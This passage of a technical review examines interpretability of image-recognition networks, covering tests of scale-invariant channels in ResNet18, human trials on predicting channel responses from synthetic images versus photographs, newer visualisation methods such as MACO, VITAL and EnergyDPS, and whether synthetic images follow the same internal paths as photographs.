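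The experiment used ten random sets per block and five enlargements, from 10% to 50%. The program keeps the central 231 of 256 pixels in each direction at 10%, and 128 at 50%, then resizes this crop to 224 pixels. The subject takes up between 1.1 and 2 times as much of the frame's width as in the full 256-pixel picture.

The passing channels might be more useful than average, whatever the size of the subject. To control for this, Longon kept only random sets that lowered accuracy more than the passing channels did when the photographs were not enlarged. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so there Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than the passing channels did.

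The measure is a ratio of accuracies, averaged over the N = 10 random sets:

R = (1/N) × Σ (accuracy without the passing channels / accuracy without random set i)

The important comparison is between R for enlarged photographs and R for ordinary ones. In an invented case, accuracy on ordinary photographs is 60% with the passing channels removed and 59% with a random set removed, so R is 1.017. On enlarged photographs, the accuracies are 40% and 40.4%, so R falls to 0.990. Removing the passing channels does slightly less damage than removing the random set on ordinary photographs and slightly more on enlarged ones, as expected if the network uses the passing channels to cope with size.

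In both blocks, R was lower at all five enlargements than for ordinary photographs. Longon describes the effects as small but consistent and takes them as evidence that these channels support recognition across sizes, but also acknowledges that much of the network's tolerance may come from elsewhere.

The consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. The ten trials use different random sets but the same passing channels, so they don't show whether repeating the selection would give the same result. This matters because 9 of the 23 doubly checked channels from 2024 did not pass again. The five enlargements also aren't independent tests, because they use the same photographs and channels.

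Screening the random sets may also produce part of the effect. Longon kept sets that were unusually damaging on ordinary photographs. Some will have been that damaging because of details specific to those photographs, and their damage on enlarged ones would tend to fall towards the average for random channels. R would then drop even if the passing channels had nothing to do with size. Running the same procedure on an arbitrary group of equally damaging channels would show how large this bias is.

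In block 3.1, the relaxed rule allows another explanation for the fall in the ratio. If accuracy is 59% without the passing channels and 60% without a random set, the ratio is 0.983. If enlargement lowers both accuracies by 20 percentage points, the ratio falls to 39/40, or 0.975, although the gap is still one point. The result for block 2.1 is more convincing because the stricter rule there puts the initial ratio above 1, so an equal drop in both accuracies would raise it.

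The replacement value, the centre neuron's average, may also be wrong for other positions because of ImageNet's centre bias and the padding. If a channel averages 2 at the centre and 1 elsewhere, writing 2 everywhere nearly doubles its overall level instead of preserving it. The random channels received the same treatment, but this removes the problem only if their averages vary similarly across the grid. Using each position's own average would avoid this problem.

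Even without these problems, the 2025 experiment would show only that the channels matter for enlarged photographs, since it never shrank any. Overwriting a channel after the sum removes both the input's contribution and the block's own, so it can't show that the benefit comes from adding a small pattern to a large one. A more specific test would remove one contribution at a time. If Longon's explanation is right, removing the input's contribution should mainly harm recognition of smaller subjects, and removing the block's should mainly harm recognition of larger ones.

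The paper also does not explain the circuit. If two layers detect the same pattern at different sizes, the weights that produce the two detectors should also resemble each other at different sizes. Longon says that checking this would be a more definitive test, and suggests training otherwise equivalent networks with and without a residual stream to compare how well they handle changes of size.

### Later research

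No independent replication of the scale result appears to have been published by October 2026. In the closest test, *Beyond neural predictivity*, Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues measured how unit responses in several networks change with the size of a curved shape. Their score is the median steepness of that change, so a lower score means more invariance. The best layer of a standard pretrained ResNet-18 scored 0.754, compared with 0.609 for AlexNet and 0.080 for HMAX, a model with built-in pooling across sizes.

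Scale invariance is therefore unlikely to be common among ResNet18's channels, at least for simple curves. This does not contradict the 2025 paper, because a median describes the typical unit and could stay high even if 18% of a block's channels were invariant. The shapes were also plain outlines, whereas Longon's examples include textures and cylinders.

Longon suspected that superposition hides more scale-invariant features, and suggested looking for them with the method in Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), which extracts features that recur across transformed versions of the input. Longon, Klindt and Khosla also looked beyond single neurons, though not at scale invariance, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025). They trained identical networks from different random starts and measured how well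 the networks' units matched. In deep layers, the match improved when they compared sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. If the same holds in ResNet18, a search that compares channel 80 only with channel 80 will miss any pattern spread over several channels.

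## What people can predict from the images

Someone who understands what a channel responds to should be able to predict its response to a photograph they haven't seen before. The displays of ResNet18's channels don't test this, because there is no known answer against which to check a viewer's judgement that two spotted textures match. In controlled trials, participants look at synthetic images, photographs or both, and then predict something about the channel that the researchers have already computed, so their predictions can be checked.

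In the main trials on convolutional networks, a channel's response is its average activation over the whole grid. None measured a centre neuron, so their percentages apply directly only to whole-channel images.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues published the first of these trials in 2021, using InceptionV1. The participant sees two test photographs in the middle of the screen. One excites the channel strongly, and the other is among the 20 validation photographs that excite it least. Two sets of nine reference images appear at the sides, one set that excites the channel strongly and one that excites it least. The participant picks the test photograph that belongs with the exciting set, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the correct answer. Guessing would be right half the time.

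Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in Experiment I, which covered 45 channels across the nine main layers. Each participant answered questions about every channel with synthetic references, with photographs and with no references. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs and close to chance without references. If a participant either knows the answer or guesses, these scores mean they knew it in 64% of cases with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. With photographs, their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster, and they were much more often very confident.

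Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels. Borowski and colleagues varied the number of reference images in each set (one or nine) and, in half of the formats, left out the set that activated the channel least. Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all four formats. Adding references improved scores for both kinds of image, but more for photographs.

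Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison online before starting a different experiment. They recruited 260 people, gave each only one kind of reference, and used one channel from each of the nine layers.

| Trial | References | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
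|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | Nine most and nine least exciting | 82% | 92% |
| Experiment II | Nine most and nine least exciting | 72% | 91% |
| Experiment II | One most exciting only | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | Nine most and nine least exciting | 65% | 84% |

In the three trials with nine references of each type, the score for synthetic images ranged from 65% to 82%, so 82% is the best result rather than a typical one. Because the trials differed in channels, participants and settings, the cause of this variation is unclear. Photographs gave higher scores than synthetic images in all three.

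Borowski and colleagues made the task easy, to find out how much the images could help at best. The test photograph that strongly activated the channel came from places 91 to 110 in the channel's ranking of the 50,000 validation images, so even this harder choice was an extreme example.

### Why photographs had the advantage

The test images were photographs, which may have given reference photographs an advantage over feature visualisations. Participants could match a photograph of a dog with nine others without having to work out how a synthetic fur pattern would look on a real animal.

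Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because the purpose of explaining a network is mainly to understand how it behaves on them. They add that supporters of synthetic images see an advantage in not relying on natural photographs, because this supposedly lets the images show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the greater precision should have helped participants, but it didn't.

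This reply is convincing for anyone who wants to predict responses to photographs, but it doesn't show whether synthetic images contain less information or whether people find that information harder to apply. Test images that are neither photographs nor optimised images, such as the plain drawn curves used to study the curve detectors, could help distinguish these explanations.

The synthetic images also excited the channels about ten times as much as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation early to match the activations, but the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. Researchers therefore can't make the comparison fairer simply by equalising the activations.

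More seriously, participants may find the right answer by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the least exciting photographs clearly show corn, while the most exciting ones have no easily named pattern. A participant can match one test photograph to the corn and choose the other. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the exciting references with images containing little or no information about the feature. If the task measured only understanding, participants would perform at chance in this control.

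Some participants in the original trial used elimination, and three said the least exciting images were important to their decisions. But elimination can't account for the whole result, because participants in Experiment II who saw one exciting photograph and no least exciting ones were still right 73% of the time.

Expertise made no measurable difference in Experiment II (p = 0.44). In Experiment I, nine of the 45 channels were hand-picked for their readable images, and participants did only slightly better on them. The improvement was significant when the researchers combined synthetic images and photographs (p = 0.035), but not for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59) alone. With so few hand-picked channels, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

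The overall result sometimes reversed for individual channels. For one channel in mixed4d, nine of the ten participants were right with photographs but only four with synthetic images. One channel in mixed5b showed the opposite, with nine right with synthetic images and four with photographs. Ten answers per channel is a small sample, but these cases suggest that one kind of image can be useful where the other fails.

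A correct prediction doesn't necessarily mean the participant could describe the feature. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and couldn't tell how they had done it. Participants also disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

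A participant can choose between two photographs without knowing which part of the picture matters. The second task in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study directly tests the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they isolate the cause of an activation.

The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each with a uniform colour. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eye should pick the copy in which the eye is visible.

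The trial used 18 channels of InceptionV1, two from each main layer. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different set of references:

- nine synthetic images;
- nine photographs;
- five photographs and four synthetic images (the mixed condition);
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except for the most important square;
- no references.

Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images (68% according to the paper's abstract), between 66% and 67% in the other three groups with reference images, and 60% with no reference images. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test in every condition and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort or misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the low scores.

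People scored 60% without references, so they can often guess which square matters from the photograph alone. Zimmermann and colleagues tested several simple rules that use no information about the channel. Choosing the copy with less of the main object hidden was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. People who saw references scored only about four points higher than these rules.

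The rule about the main object may be more accurate than 63%. That figure is the average for three researchers, who each had to decide what the main object was. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the majority vote of the three instead, the rule was right 70% of the time, more often than any group of online participants. A vote cancels out individual mistakes, so 63% is the fairer comparison with individual participants. Even so, much of what people get right in this task may come from knowing what photographs usually look like.

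The mixed condition is the most direct test of whether synthetic images and photographs work better together. *Feature Visualization* proposed in 2017 that the two might complement each other, which led Borowski and colleagues to suggest such a test. Zimmermann and colleagues expected that the mixture might combine the precision of synthetic images with the familiarity of photographs, but participants did no better with it than with nine images of one kind.

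This result is evidence against combining synthetic images with photographs, but only for quick predictions. The total stayed at nine, so the four synthetic images replaced four photographs, whereas a display like Longon's adds the synthetic image to all nine photographs. The typical participant answered in 4 to 9 seconds, too little time to compare the two kinds carefully. The uncertainty was three to five points in most groups, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

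Blurring the photographs outside a fixed square showed participants which part mattered most, but this didn't help either. This is some evidence that cropping photographs doesn't make them easier to interpret, although a fixed square is not the same as a neuron's receptive field.

The task itself is limited by its fixed-size squares, which can't cover an irregular feature exactly and may hide unrelated parts of the image. Participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some of the errors came from pairs whose effects were almost equal. Difficulty also varied widely between channels. Participants scored clearly below chance on one channel in mixed3b, but did very well on one in mixed5a that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

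### Less extreme photographs and other networks

These early trials used only InceptionV1 and photographs from the ends of the ranking. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks by giving the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 people online. They chose 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit. In the convolutional networks, a unit was again a channel averaged over its grid.

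With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for each of the nine networks. They did as well with GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) as with any other network, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some had trained on 400 million images. They did worse with ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs in the comparison, than with GoogLeNet.

Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every network where the researchers tested both. The researchers adjusted the optimisation for each unit until the synthetic images excited it at least as much as any photograph in the dataset, so weak optimisation doesn't explain the difference. Synthetic images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but still far less helpful than photographs. The comparison excludes vision transformers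 such as ViT because the researchers had no satisfactory way to make synthetic images for them.

The most important result is that accuracy fell when the test photographs were less extreme. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers kept the same references but took the exciting test photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and made the other one less extreme too. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, but accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and was close to chance with synthetic images. With photographs as references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme test photographs were not necessarily easy with less extreme ones.

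Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether this test was unfair. If the activations formed separate peaks, the references might come from one peak and the test photographs from another, with different content in each. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units, and each had a single peak with smooth tails. This makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out. A polysemantic channel could respond strongly to cats and moderately to cars and still have a smooth distribution, because the activations for cats and cars would overlap. Participants would then fail because the references showed only cats.

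In either case, a description based on the top nine photographs may not apply to the top 1%. This is the main practical reason to look at photographs from several activation intervals before naming a channel.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with synthetic images. Participants' more confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when they had photographs as references, but for at most two networks when they had synthetic images. A researcher who feels certain about what a synthetic image shows should still test the idea.

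The study found no simple way to predict which units people would understand. It made little difference how concentrated a unit's activation was within the image or how rarely the unit was active. In most of the networks, the layer's position also mattered little. Scores with synthetic images and with photographs were moderately correlated in only a few networks. This is consistent with Experiment I, where some channels were easy with one kind of image and hard with the other.

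### Scoring channels without participants

Trials with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

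Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the exciting and least exciting test photographs, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the two sets of references. The program calculates s(q, E), the average similarity between a test photograph and a set, for all four combinations. The probability of a correct answer is then

p = σ(α × [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 0.5. The constant α sets how confident the program's predictions are. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 different sets of images for the same unit.

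Suppose the exciting photograph has a similarity of 0.60 to the exciting references and 0.40 to the others, while the least exciting photograph scores 0.45 and 0.55. The difference in square brackets is 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30. The paper gives α as 0.16, which would make p 0.51. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no unit could score above 0.66 with this α, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. The researchers probably divided by 0.16 rather than multiplying by it, which gives 0.87 in this example. Anyone reimplementing the score should check the researchers' code.

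The score agrees well with people's answers from the 2023 trial, with a correlation of 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. With only about 30 answers per unit, chance variation would limit the correlation for individual units to about 0.82 even if the score were perfect.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the score on units that people had not yet seen. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. The highest-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest-scoring averaged 0.63 and 0.59. In a new trial, 236 people did better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones. Results for random units, taken from the 2023 trial, fell in between. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers made the prediction before collecting the new answers.

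They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) ranking first. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, a relationship that had not appeared for photographs in the nine-network trial. InceptionV1 may therefore make channels seem more readable than they generally are.

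Scores also varied with position in the network, a pattern the smaller trial couldn't detect. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily and then dropped in the last tenth. Wider layers had higher scores, as expected if more channels mean less superposition, although width may vary along with depth and other properties. An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference in scores between a layer's own units and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

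A high score doesn't mean a unit is useful to the network. In a ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained, the average score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with ones that are harder to recognise.

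The score also has the weaknesses of the task it automates. It normally uses the most extreme photographs, and DreamSim can find the right answer by elimination, just as a person can. The score's agreement with people shows that it predicts how they do on the task, but doesn't show that the task measures understanding.

### Newer trials and the centre neuron

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clearly the example images share a theme and, separately, whether they show several unrelated themes. It compares these scores with people's judgements in user studies. *AutoPsych* uses models like DreamSim to pick the odd one out among a unit's top images. Neither method needs a set of least exciting images for comparison, so elimination is less of a concern. But both start from the images that excite the unit most, so a high score wouldn't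 show that the theme continues lower in the ranking.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a trial in which people match groups of 24 photographs taken from the top or bottom of a channel's ranking. The trial includes an untrained network as a control, which is useful because people may be able to predict some of its channels from colour alone. Other researchers have used trials to compare ways of making synthetic images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a trial in which 174 people did the task with covered squares, and Gorgun ran a study with 58.

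In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked participants to predict where in a new image a feature would activate, using a visualisation of the feature and maps of the important areas as references. This task is harder to solve by elimination, and it tests whether people know which part of the picture matters. The study used sparse-autoencoder features from vision transformers. People found the features of self-supervised and foundation models consistently harder to predict than those of models trained on labelled images, which again suggests that more capable networks aren't necessarily easier to interpret.

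No trial of centre neurons appears to have been published by October 2026. Borowski and colleagues listed visualisations centred on a single neuron for future work. The warning about less extreme photographs probably applies to centre neurons too, since their top nine photographs are an equally small sample of the ranking. Confidence probably has limited value here as well, because that finding concerns how people interpret synthetic images in general.

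The size of the gap between synthetic images and photographs may differ for centre-neuron images. A centre-neuron image usually shows its pattern only once, so it might be easier to compare with a photograph of a single object. The top photographs would also change because the scoring rule would be different. In the early blocks of ResNet18, most of each photograph would be irrelevant to the centre neuron, so participants might do much better with crops than with whole pictures.

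The task with covered squares would need a different design. In block 1.1 of ResNet18, the centre neuron's receptive field is 43 pixels wide, so a 90-pixel square could cover it completely. Participants could then answer correctly every time by picking the copy with its middle uncovered, without knowing anything about the channel. In the original trial, the square was 40% as wide as the image. A square 40% as wide as the receptive field would be about 17 pixels wide in block 1.1 and 84 in block 3.1, and it would be placed entirely within the field in both copies.

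## Newer ways to make the synthetic image look natural

In the trials with people, photographs usually helped more than synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe or a similar one. This may be because those synthetic images look so little like photographs. Several newer methods therefore constrain the image more tightly.

### What a stronger constraint costs

A stronger constraint makes the picture more readable, but also makes it harder to tell which parts come from the neuron. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, sort earlier methods into three groups: those that suppress high frequencies, those that transform the image during optimisation, and those that search only among pictures a generative model can produce. The third group gives the most realistic results, but Fel and colleagues consider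 it impossible to tell what in those pictures came from the network under study.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) steered an image generator towards both a strong activation of one feature in a vision network and a text prompt describing a great white shark. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41, and the content changed completely. Very different pictures can therefore produce similar activations, and the added constraint can determine which one appears.

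A constraint can also lower the activation. In 2023, Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the added noise from their own method while making class images for a vision transformer. The average class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ, rose from 208 to 325. They also warn that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature that the network relies on.

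### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

Each wave in an image has a strength, called its magnitude, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. The 2017 recipe slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't limit how strong they can become. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and found far more energy at high frequencies than in photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

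Their alternative, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), changes only the phases:

φ\* = arg max over φ of E[ L(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ], where r is the average of |F(x)| over photographs

F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ converts the waves back into pixels, L is the response under study and τ is a random transformation. If a wave has a magnitude of 3, the optimiser can slide it across the image but can't make it stronger or weaker. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The procedure is:

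1. Average the magnitudes of the ImageNet photographs, which only has to be done once.
2. Give each wave a random phase and convert the result to pixels.
3. Take a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, enlarge it to the network's input size and add slight noise.
4. Change the phases to raise the response, then return to step 3 with the new image, for 256 steps in all.

The program also averages the gradients at each pixel over the whole run and uses the averages as a transparency mask, which hides the areas that mattered least.

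The 2023 evaluation covered only images made for class outputs, 500 from each of three networks. For a ResNet, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of the MACO images, compared with 20% to 64% of the images from the 2017 recipe. FID improved only from 318 to 313.

Fel and colleagues also gave 174 people the task with covered squares, using 19 classes, such as peacock and broccoli, in three networks. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with masked MACO images as with images from the 2017 recipe, and 1.9 times as high with unmasked MACO images. The 2017 images gave no significant advantage over no reference images. This is good evidence that MACO improves on the 2017 recipe for familiar classes, but no group saw photographs.

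For intermediate channels, the paper offers only example pictures, from vision transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) also rely on example pictures in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They optimised Fourier coefficients for channels in MobileNet, ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer. Judging by eye, they describe a progression in MobileNet from edges to object parts.

### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

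In 2025 Gorgun replaced the goal of maximising the activation. The method, VITAL, makes an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For an intermediate channel, it works as follows:

1. Cut the training photographs into patches and keep the 50 that give the channel the highest average activation, with no more than one from each photograph.
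2. Run the patches through the network. For each channel in several earlier layers, sort the activations by size and average them across the patches, rank by rank.
3. Start from a random image and sort its activations in the same way.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the squared difference between activations of the same rank, with small penalties for noise.

Suppose an earlier channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions, and the patches' activations, sorted from largest to smallest, average 9, 2 and 0. The targets for the three positions are then 9, 0 and 2, and the mean squared difference is (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6. A picture with many copies of a pattern has too many high activations to match the targets well, so the comparison discourages repetition.

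Matching activation distributions alone would also reproduce the background. If the patches for a beak detector often contain grass, the channels that respond to grass will be active too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target channel, before comparing the distributions.

The drawback is that the synthetic image depends on the top-activating photographs. If they mostly show clocks, parts of clocks can enter the image unless the relevance weights remove them. A VITAL image that matches the photographs is therefore weaker evidence than a matching image optimised for activation alone.

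One of Gorgun's tests on class images shows that the network's response may not reveal such contamination. Adding 20 photographs of other subjects to the reference set reduced the share of images that CLIP recognised from 67% to 47%. ResNet50, the network under study, still recognised 99.9% of them.

The table gives Gorgun's main results for ResNet50. The first row uses the Fourier form of the 2017 recipe, but with MACO's crops, noise and learning rate, so it isn't the original recipe.

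| Method | Class images recognised by ResNet50 | Class images recognised by CLIP | AUC against top 50 photographs, 90 intermediate channels | Correct with covered squares, 9 intermediate channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21% | 7% | 0.31 | 87% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 0.26 | 89% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 0.56 | 95% |

For comparison, CLIP recognised 69% of real photographs. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a synthetic image excites a channel more strongly than a photograph from the channel's top 50 does. VITAL's AUC of 0.56 is only slightly above 0.5, which would mean even odds.

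The other two AUC values are surprisingly low, given that synthetic images excited the channels about ten times as much as photographs did in the first trial with people. MACO's 29% is also hard to reconcile with the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues reported for a different ResNet. Some of VITAL's advantage may therefore come from running the competing methods with poor settings.

Gorgun's first user study had 58 participants. In one part, they rated how well images of ten intermediate channels matched the patches that most activated those channels. VITAL received far more high ratings than MACO, but this task favours VITAL because it builds its images from such patches. In another part, participants described class images in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL images were closer to the correct class. This result is more convincing because they had no label or photograph to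 match.

The covered-squares results come from a second study with 42 people. For intermediate channels, each method's percentage is based on 126 answers, so VITAL's lead over MACO is only eight answers. The study had no group without reference images. In a pilot for the MACO study, people without reference images were right 83% of the time, and Fel and colleagues changed the placement of one square to make the task harder. If Gorgun's version was as easy as that pilot, people could have achieved most of the 95% by guessing which part of a photograph matters.

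### EnergyDPS: using a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. EnergyDPS, a method by Zhou and colleagues, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as its constraint.

They look for a whole distribution of images rather than a single best image. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation for image x. They want the distribution q that stays closest to p while reaching an average activation of at least m:

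minimise KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log(q(x)/p(x)) ], subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

The solution is q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β s(x)), where a higher β gives more weight to activation. With β = 0.5, the exponential factor is e² ≈ 7.4 times larger for an image with an activation of 10 than for one with an activation of 6. The image with the higher activation will still appear less often if it is a hundred times rarer under p(x).

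Zhou and colleagues compare this with a hard threshold, which keeps natural images above a certain activation and discards the rest, much as a ranking of photographs does. They prove that, for the same average activation, q is at least as close to p as the thresholded distribution is, because both meet the condition and q is defined as the closest distribution that does. They equate interpretability with closeness to p, so the proof doesn't show that people understand images from q better.

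To draw an image from q, the program repeats these steps:

1. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one.
2. Run this estimate through the network under study and compute the gradient of the activation.
3. Remove a little noise and shift the image slightly in the direction of the gradient.

This only approximates q, because the exact correction at each step depends on a distribution that nobody can calculate.

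The main test used 100 features from a sparse-autoencoder variant trained on one intermediate layer of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Each feature's score combined its maximum and mean activation over the grid. Four people and two AI models viewed images in sets of four, without knowing which method produced them, and rated how clearly each set shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4.

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average. The four human raters gave it averages of 2.90, 2.31, 3.57 and 2.73, compared with 2.77, 1.97, 1.02 and 2.31 for MACO, so the size of the advantage depended heavily on the rater. The MACO images may not represent Fel and colleagues' method, since Zhou and colleagues describe their version as optimising pixels directly. Zhou and colleagues did not compare EnergyDPS with the 2017 recipe, and the raters did not judge photographs.

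Clear images can also be misleading. A diffusion model could produce four clear images of dogs for a feature that responds only to fur, and people would rate them highly. Asking people to predict the feature's response to new images would reveal this mistake.

EnergyDPS did less well on individual neurons than on sparse-autoencoder features. In a small test, an AI model gave 100 neurons an average rating of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for 100 features. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to superposition.

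The choice of diffusion model also affects the images. When the model was trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. Zhou and colleagues conclude that readers should interpret the images relative to the chosen model.

Other methods control a diffusion model through text. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a prompt for Stable Diffusion so that the resulting image activates chosen neurons in intermediate or output layers. On one DINOv3 feature, Zhou and colleagues reached an activation of only 1.4 with DEXTER, while other methods reached about 15. One feature is little evidence, but it may well be difficult to specify a texture or shape that has no name through a prompt.

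### Applying these methods to one centre neuron

None of these papers tests a centre neuron, so we have to infer the likely effects. The main problem is that the neuron's receptive field may cover only a small part of the image, while a constraint on the whole image also shapes the rest.

MACO fixes the magnitudes, which also fixes the image's total contrast. In block 1.1 of ResNet18, the receptive field covers about 1/27 of the image. To leave the rest plain grey, the optimiser would have to fit all the contrast into the receptive field, at about five times the usual strength, which is more than a screen can display. MACO therefore has to put patterns outside the receptive field, where they can't affect the neuron.

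Another problem is that MACO's crops would make the result look more like a channel image. The neuron's position in the grid stays fixed, but each crop brings a different part of the image into its receptive field. This rewards copies of the pattern across the image, as strong jitter does. Keeping every crop centred would reduce the effect.

EnergyDPS would probably fill in the surroundings most convincingly. If the neuron responds to a patch of fur, the diffusion model may generate a whole dog around it, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the neuron detects dogs.

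VITAL may have less of this problem, because activations that can't reach the centre neuron have no relevance to it. The area outside the receptive field should therefore stay close to the initial noise. Gorgun observes that irrelevant areas remain mostly noise, although not in a test of centre neurons. The reference patches would also need to be ranked by the centre neuron's activation instead of the channel's average.

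Greying out everything outside the receptive field would remove most of the misleading content in early blocks. It would help much less in block 3.1, where the theoretical receptive field covers most of the image but its outer parts probably have little influence. A transparency mask based on the centre neuron's gradients would be more useful there.

### Comparison with top-activating photographs

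None of these papers shows that its images help people understand a channel better than top-activating photographs do. The only direct comparison, Gorgun's AUC of 0.56, is about how strongly the images excite 90 intermediate channels.

MACO did well on the task with covered squares, so it might beat photographs there. In the 2021 trial on InceptionV1, photographs and images from the 2017 recipe were about equally helpful on that task, so a clear improvement on the recipe might be enough. But Fel and colleagues tested class outputs, not intermediate channels. When people had to choose between two photographs, images from the 2017 recipe were clearly less helpful than reference photographs, and these papers report no results on that task for any of the newer methods.

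## Do synthetic images reflect how a network handles photographs?

The trials with people measured how well viewers can use a synthetic image, but not whether the network processes that image as it processes a photograph. Many combinations of activity in earlier layers can produce the same activation. A channel might respond to photographs of cats because earlier channels detect ears and whiskers, but respond to its own synthetic image because thousands of earlier neurons each react slightly to an unnatural texture. The image would then be a poor guide to how the channel processes photographs of cats, even if it activated the channel strongly.

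In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this problem in an ordinary network. They also proved limits on what anyone can infer from a maximising image, and showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead. Some of them had also worked on the trials with people.

### Path similarity

The measurement uses the output units of InceptionV1, each of which scores one ImageNet class. It compares synthetic images for a class with photographs of that class:

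1. Run a synthetic image and a photograph through the network and record every activation in one layer.
2. Rank each image's activations from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's rank correlation). It is 1 if both images put the neurons in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.
4. Repeat for other pairs of images and for all 138 layers and sub-layers.

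Photographs of unrelated things also correlate to some extent, so the raw number is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues therefore placed it on a scale between two baselines:

normalised similarity = (s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, s_different is the average for photographs of different classes, and s_synthetic is the average between synthetic images and photographs of the same class. If a layer had s_same = 0.40, s_different = 0.30 and s_synthetic = 0.31, its normalised similarity would be 0.1.

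The normalised similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1 and rose only in the later layers. So in most of the network, a synthetic image for a class is no closer to photographs of that class than photographs of other classes are. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images.

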